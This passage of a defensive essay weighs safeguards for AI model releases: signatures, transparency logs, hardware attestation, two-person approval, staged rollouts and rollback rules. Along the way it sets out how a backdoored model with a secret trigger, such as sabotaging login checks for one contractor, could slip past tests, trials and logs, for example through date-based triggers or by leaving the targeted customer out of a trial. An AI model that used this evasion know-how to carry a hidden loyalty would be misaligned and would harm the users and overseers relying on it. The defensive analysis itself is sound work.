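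A server signs the timestamp automatically, so that key has to stay online, where an intruder might reach it. But someone who steals it can't approve a new file. The root keys stay offline, and a developer can require signatures from several of them, such as three of five. A thief with two of those keys could not replace any others, and the other three keyholders could cancel the stolen ones.

In a hosted AI service, the servers would refuse to load any model without enough valid signatures. A signed snapshot would be especially useful if it covered the weights, system prompt, filters and routing rules together, because an attacker might not need to write anything new. Pairing this month's model with last year's weaker filter would do harm even though the company had approved both. Grok's failure in July 2025 was an accident of roughly this kind, in which an update brought old instructions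 back into use.

The framework does not check whether a file's contents are safe. Its specification calls the files "opaque to the framework", so a backdoored model with the right signatures would pass. According to the specification, safe recovery is nearly impossible if attackers obtain enough root keys to meet the threshold.

Somebody also has to set the number of required signatures. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-23992* (2026) describes a bug in go-tuf, a program that implements The Update Framework. If an intruder or a careless administrator set that number to zero, the program accepted files with no signatures. Go-tuf's developers have fixed the bug, but an AI company could make the same mistake in its own approval software. Whoever can edit the signature rule has more power than any single keyholder, and in a hosted service that person probably works for the AI company.

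### A public log of every release

A developer that controls both the keys and the servers can sign an extra version in secret and send it to one customer. A transparency log makes this harder to hide. For each release, the developer adds an entry containing at least the release's hash. Each new entry changes a short summary value computed from the whole log, so nobody can delete or alter an old entry without contradicting the summaries that outsiders have saved. The user's software rejects any version missing from the log.

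A public log of updates would have helped against the Notepad++ attack, in which only selected users received the malicious file. ENISA (2026), the European Union's cybersecurity agency, cites a similar case in a draft advisory on update mechanisms. In 2019, attackers used the computer maker ASUS's own update service to send malicious files to specific users. With a log, such attackers would have to list the malicious version publicly or show their victims a false log. People who compared summaries of the log would discover the false one.

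An entry for a system prompt could include the full text. If xAI's prompts had gone into such a log automatically, the log would probably have contained the instructions behind Grok's July failure, provided it also covered instructions supplied by other code.

Companies that keep their weights private would publish only a hash. An outsider could tell from a new hash that the model had changed, but not whether the change was a friendlier tone or a secret loyalty. The hash would be more useful after an incident. If an auditor asked for the model in service on a certain day, the company couldn't hand over a clean substitute, because its hash wouldn't match the published one. The company could still claim to have deleted the original, so the log would need a rule about how long companies must keep old versions.

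A log creates evidence of a bad release but doesn't prevent one, and the evidence helps only if somebody looks at it. Someone chatting with a hosted model also can't compute the hash of what is running on the developer's server, so they need another way to check that the server is running the version in the public log entry.

### Proof of which software is running

Apple's Private Cloud Compute makes that connection. It handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains the design, which in simplified form works like this:

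1. Apple puts hashes of all the code in each release into an append-only public log.
2. When a server starts, its security hardware allows only code that Apple has signed, and measures that code.
3. The server sends the user's phone the measurement, backed by a certified key that nobody can copy out of the hardware.
4. The phone looks for a matching release in the log. If it finds one, it encrypts the request so that only approved servers can read it.

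An intruder who replaced the software on a server would get no requests, because phones would not recognise the new software's measurement. Apple also left out the remote shell, which administrators normally use to log in to a running machine and change it. The server can't load new code once it is running, and the same protection covers the model's files. Swapping the model on a server would be very difficult under this design.

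Apple also tried to stop attackers from singling anyone out. The routing information doesn't identify the user, and a relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address. To target one person, an attacker would have to compromise much of the system and risk discovery. This design works well against a provider that sends chosen accounts to a different model, but it wouldn't stop the backdoored coding assistant, because everyone would receive the same model and the contractor's name would be in the request itself.

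The design also does not protect users from Apple. *PCC* (2024), by the security company Trail of Bits, points out that such proofs give users only limited guarantees, because Apple effectively owns the keys behind them. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes an extension to Google's data centres, where the proof for the most sensitive components depends on at least two independent manufacturers. This reduces the need to trust any one chip maker, but Apple retains "complete control over PCC software", and its devices accept only software that Apple has approved. Apple also supplies the software on the phones that do the checking.

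A dishonest executive would now have to act in public. To pass the phones' checks, a bad release would need an entry in the log, and Apple couldn't later remove that entry without leaving a trace. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* offers tools that let outsiders list the releases, check that the log is consistent and download the programs. The company promises to publish each release within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if an update replaces it. A bad release could therefore serve users for weeks before researchers could study it. They might then find malicious code, but if the harm were in the weights, they would again have to rely on the unreliable detection methods.

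The design is worth copying for hosted AI, though it would make some repairs slower because staff can't log in to a faulty server and fix it, even in an emergency. They have to build, sign and log a new release.

### Two people for every change

In a careful version of multi-party authorization, an engineer submits a change and the system computes its hash. A second person reads the change and approves that exact hash. The deployment software refuses anything whose hash lacks two approvals, so the engineer can't deploy edits made after the review. For new models, Banerjee and Aarne add that someone independent should confirm that the deployed model is the authorized one, and that the logs should record who approved it, which tests it took and how it is supposed to behave.

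Suppose 50 employees can each deploy a change alone, and each has an independent 0.5% chance of being compromised, whether because they have turned dishonest or because an attacker controls their account. The chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or about 22%. If two people must approve each change, an attack requires at least two compromised employees.

| People who can approve | One approval needed | Two approvals needed |
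|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 0.1% |

Reducing the number of approvers matters as much as requiring a second signature. Fifty people form 1,225 possible pairs, any of which could approve a malicious change, while ten people form 45. The two-person figures may be somewhat too high, because two compromised employees might be working for different attackers, or too low, because someone who has taken over one account will look for a second.

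These figures assume that approvers act independently, which they don't if one executive can order both people to approve. If that executive has the same 0.5% chance of being dishonest and both employees would obey, the overall risk with ten approvers rises from 0.1% to about 0.6%. A third approver who also obeys would barely reduce it. To protect against an executive, at least one approver must be able to refuse without losing their job, and may need to work for someone else. This could be a board director, an outside auditor or a major customer. The Pentagon already has such a veto over the copies of Claude on its classified networks.

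Approvers can also fail to be independent for technical reasons. An administrator who can reset everyone's password can log in as two approvers and approve a change alone. If AI agents review the changes, two copies of the same model may have the same loyalty, so they should count as one approver.

Approvers also have to understand what they approve. A second person who read the sentence about login checks and the contractor would probably ask what it was for. If the same person were shown a new set of weights, they would see billions of numbers and a page of test results, and a backdoored model would pass those tests. The two-person rule therefore works best for system prompts and ordinary code, which are also the layers an insider can change fastest. The rule is less useful when a company reserves it for major model releases.

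### Releasing to a few users first

The first stage of a staged rollout works as a trial. Its chance of revealing a fault depends on how often the fault appears and how often people report it.

Suppose a trial covers *n* conversations, a share *q* of them show the fault, and users report a share *d* of those. Each conversation then has a chance *qd* of producing a report, so the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − *qd*)ⁿ, or about 1 − exp(−*nqd*).

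A small trial can catch an obvious fault. If 1% of conversations go wrong and users report 5% of those, 10,000 conversations give a 99% chance of at least one report. CrowdStrike would very probably have caught its faulty file this way, since the file crashed the computers that loaded it.

Sabotage of the coding assistant is harder to detect in a trial. If the contractor's name appears in one conversation in a million, a trial of 10 million conversations would contain about ten faulty answers. If users notice and report 5% of the faulty login checks, the chance of even one report would be about 39%. Raising that chance to 95% would take 60 million conversations. Someone at the company would then have to recognise that one complaint about bad code, among thousands, is a sign of sabotage.

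A trial release can't reveal a change that targets one customer if that customer isn't in the trial, however many others take part. A random trial of 1% of customers has a 99% chance of missing any particular one, and an insider who chooses the participants can leave the target out. A company could give its most sensitive customers their own trial before each full release, so that they receive the change while their staff are looking for problems. An attacker could still avoid detection by adding a second trigger condition, such as a date after the trial ends.

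Staged rollout is mainly a defence against mistakes. It also limits the damage from a stolen credential if the software enforces the stages and the thief can't skip them.

### Buying from several suppliers

A customer can also reduce its dependence on any one update channel. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that the US government buy models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and that employees use each company's models to check the others' work. A second company's model could catch the faulty login check, because tampering with the first company's updates would not alter it.

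The benefit of using several suppliers depends on how the customer divides the work. Suppose each of three suppliers has an independent 5% chance of being compromised. If each supplier's model handles a third of the work alone, the chance that at least one is compromised is about 14%, nearly three times the risk with a single supplier, though each attack would reach only a third of the work. If two of the three models must agree before the system acts, an attacker must compromise at least two suppliers, and the chance of that is about 0.7%. But the customer then pays for several answers to each question, and a person has to settle the many disagreements that aren't caused by an attack.

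The suppliers may not be independent, either. Developers collect much of the same public text, so one set of poisoned documents could affect several models. They may also rent computers from the same cloud company. Cross-checking also takes time, so it suits software, analysis and planning better than it suits a weapon that has to respond within seconds.

### Urgent repairs and the rollback exception

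Approvals, trials and public logs all take time, and an honest developer may not have enough of it when a dangerous fault needs fixing. In its draft advisory, ENISA recommends approval stages and a separation of duties for high-impact releases, but also tells manufacturers to avoid needless barriers that would delay security fixes. Its most practical suggestion is to release security fixes separately from new features, so that an urgent fix doesn't have to wait for other changes. The agency expects AI tools such as Anthropic's Mythos to increase the number of flaws that need repair, so the pressure for speed will probably grow.

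One possible compromise is to let one person restore an approved earlier version of the model but require two or more approvals for anything new. The company has already tested the old version and watched it in use, so an attacker who restores it can't introduce new content. ENISA comes close to this when it says products should refuse older versions unless a controlled process explicitly allows them, but it doesn't propose requiring fewer approvals to restore them.

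Under such a rule, one engineer at OpenAI could have ordered the return to the old weights as soon as it was clear that the April 2025 update had made the model too flattering. But the quicker remedy, the edit to the system prompt late on Sunday night, would have needed a second approver because the text was new. A company that adopted the rule would need at least two approvers on call at all times.

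Rollback also can't fix a flaw that every earlier version of the model shares. When Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5, customers could have used an older model, but no earlier version of Fable 5 had the missing protection.

A forced rollback can be an attack. The Update Framework lists it among the known attacks on software updates, because an old version may contain weaknesses that people have since learned to exploit. An old AI model might answer dangerous questions that the current one refuses. If an earlier model contained a secret loyalty that the company unknowingly removed in a later update, a plotter could restore that model and present the rollback as a precaution. An attacker could also keep restoring the old version whenever the company tried to release a fix.

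The one-person rule makes such attacks easier. If 50 people could each order a rollback, there would again be a 22% chance, under the figures assumed above, that at least one of them was compromised. The company should therefore keep only two or three versions available for quick restoration, remove a version as soon as someone finds a serious fault in it, and require the normal approvals to put it back. A rollback could also alert all the approvers at once and expire after a few hours unless a second person confirmed it.

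When the company restores an old version, it also has to decide whether to keep the filters added since then. Removing them loses the newer protection, but keeping them with the old weights may produce a combination nobody has tested. With only two or three versions on the list, the company could test those combinations in advance.

Software can block rollbacks by refusing any version number lower than the current one, but attackers can exploit this rule. The Update Framework's specification describes a "fast-forward" attack, in which the attacker raises the recorded version number so high that the software rejects genuine updates as old. A crude ban on rollbacks could therefore block a repair that the company needs.

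New filters need a different exception, because a newly discovered misuse may need to be blocked within hours. One person could be allowed to add a temporary filter that can block answers but not rewrite them, and that expires after a day unless a second person approves it. A dishonest employee could still use such a filter to block answers about where to vote, but this would be much easier to notice than a change that gave some voters the wrong address.

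### What AI companies had adopted by late 2026

Signing has spread mainly among companies that distribute models for others to run. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that since March 2025 the chip maker has used the OpenSSF standard to sign every model it publishes in its online catalogue. Customers can check a model with free software, but NVIDIA's instructions have them download the model, the signature and the certificate for checking it from the company's own services. An intruder who controlled those services could replace all three. A careful customer would save the certificate and investigate any unexpected change.

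HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop the standard, says Google's Kaggle, a site for sharing data and models, has also adopted it. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced version 1.0 of the free signing tool, which lets a user check whether a model was signed by the person or organisation that claims to have signed it.

In May 2025 Anthropic announced more than 100 security measures, including a two-person rule for access to weights, stricter procedures for making changes, and a rule that only approved programs may run on certain computers. The measures were designed mainly to stop sophisticated criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing the weights. The two-person rule would also hinder a model swap, but it is unclear from the announcement whether editing a system prompt requires a second person's approval.

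Apple's system is the most complete public example of a log combined with hardware proof, though Apple built it mainly to keep users' data private. OpenAI tests new versions of ChatGPT on a small number of users before a full release, and xAI publishes Grok's prompts by hand. Cline attaches a signed build record to each version of its coding tool.

Companies may use stronger controls than they announce, so a company missing from this list may still have some. But a business that pays for the ordinary hosted version of ChatGPT or Claude still has to trust the developer about which weights and instructions produced an answer.
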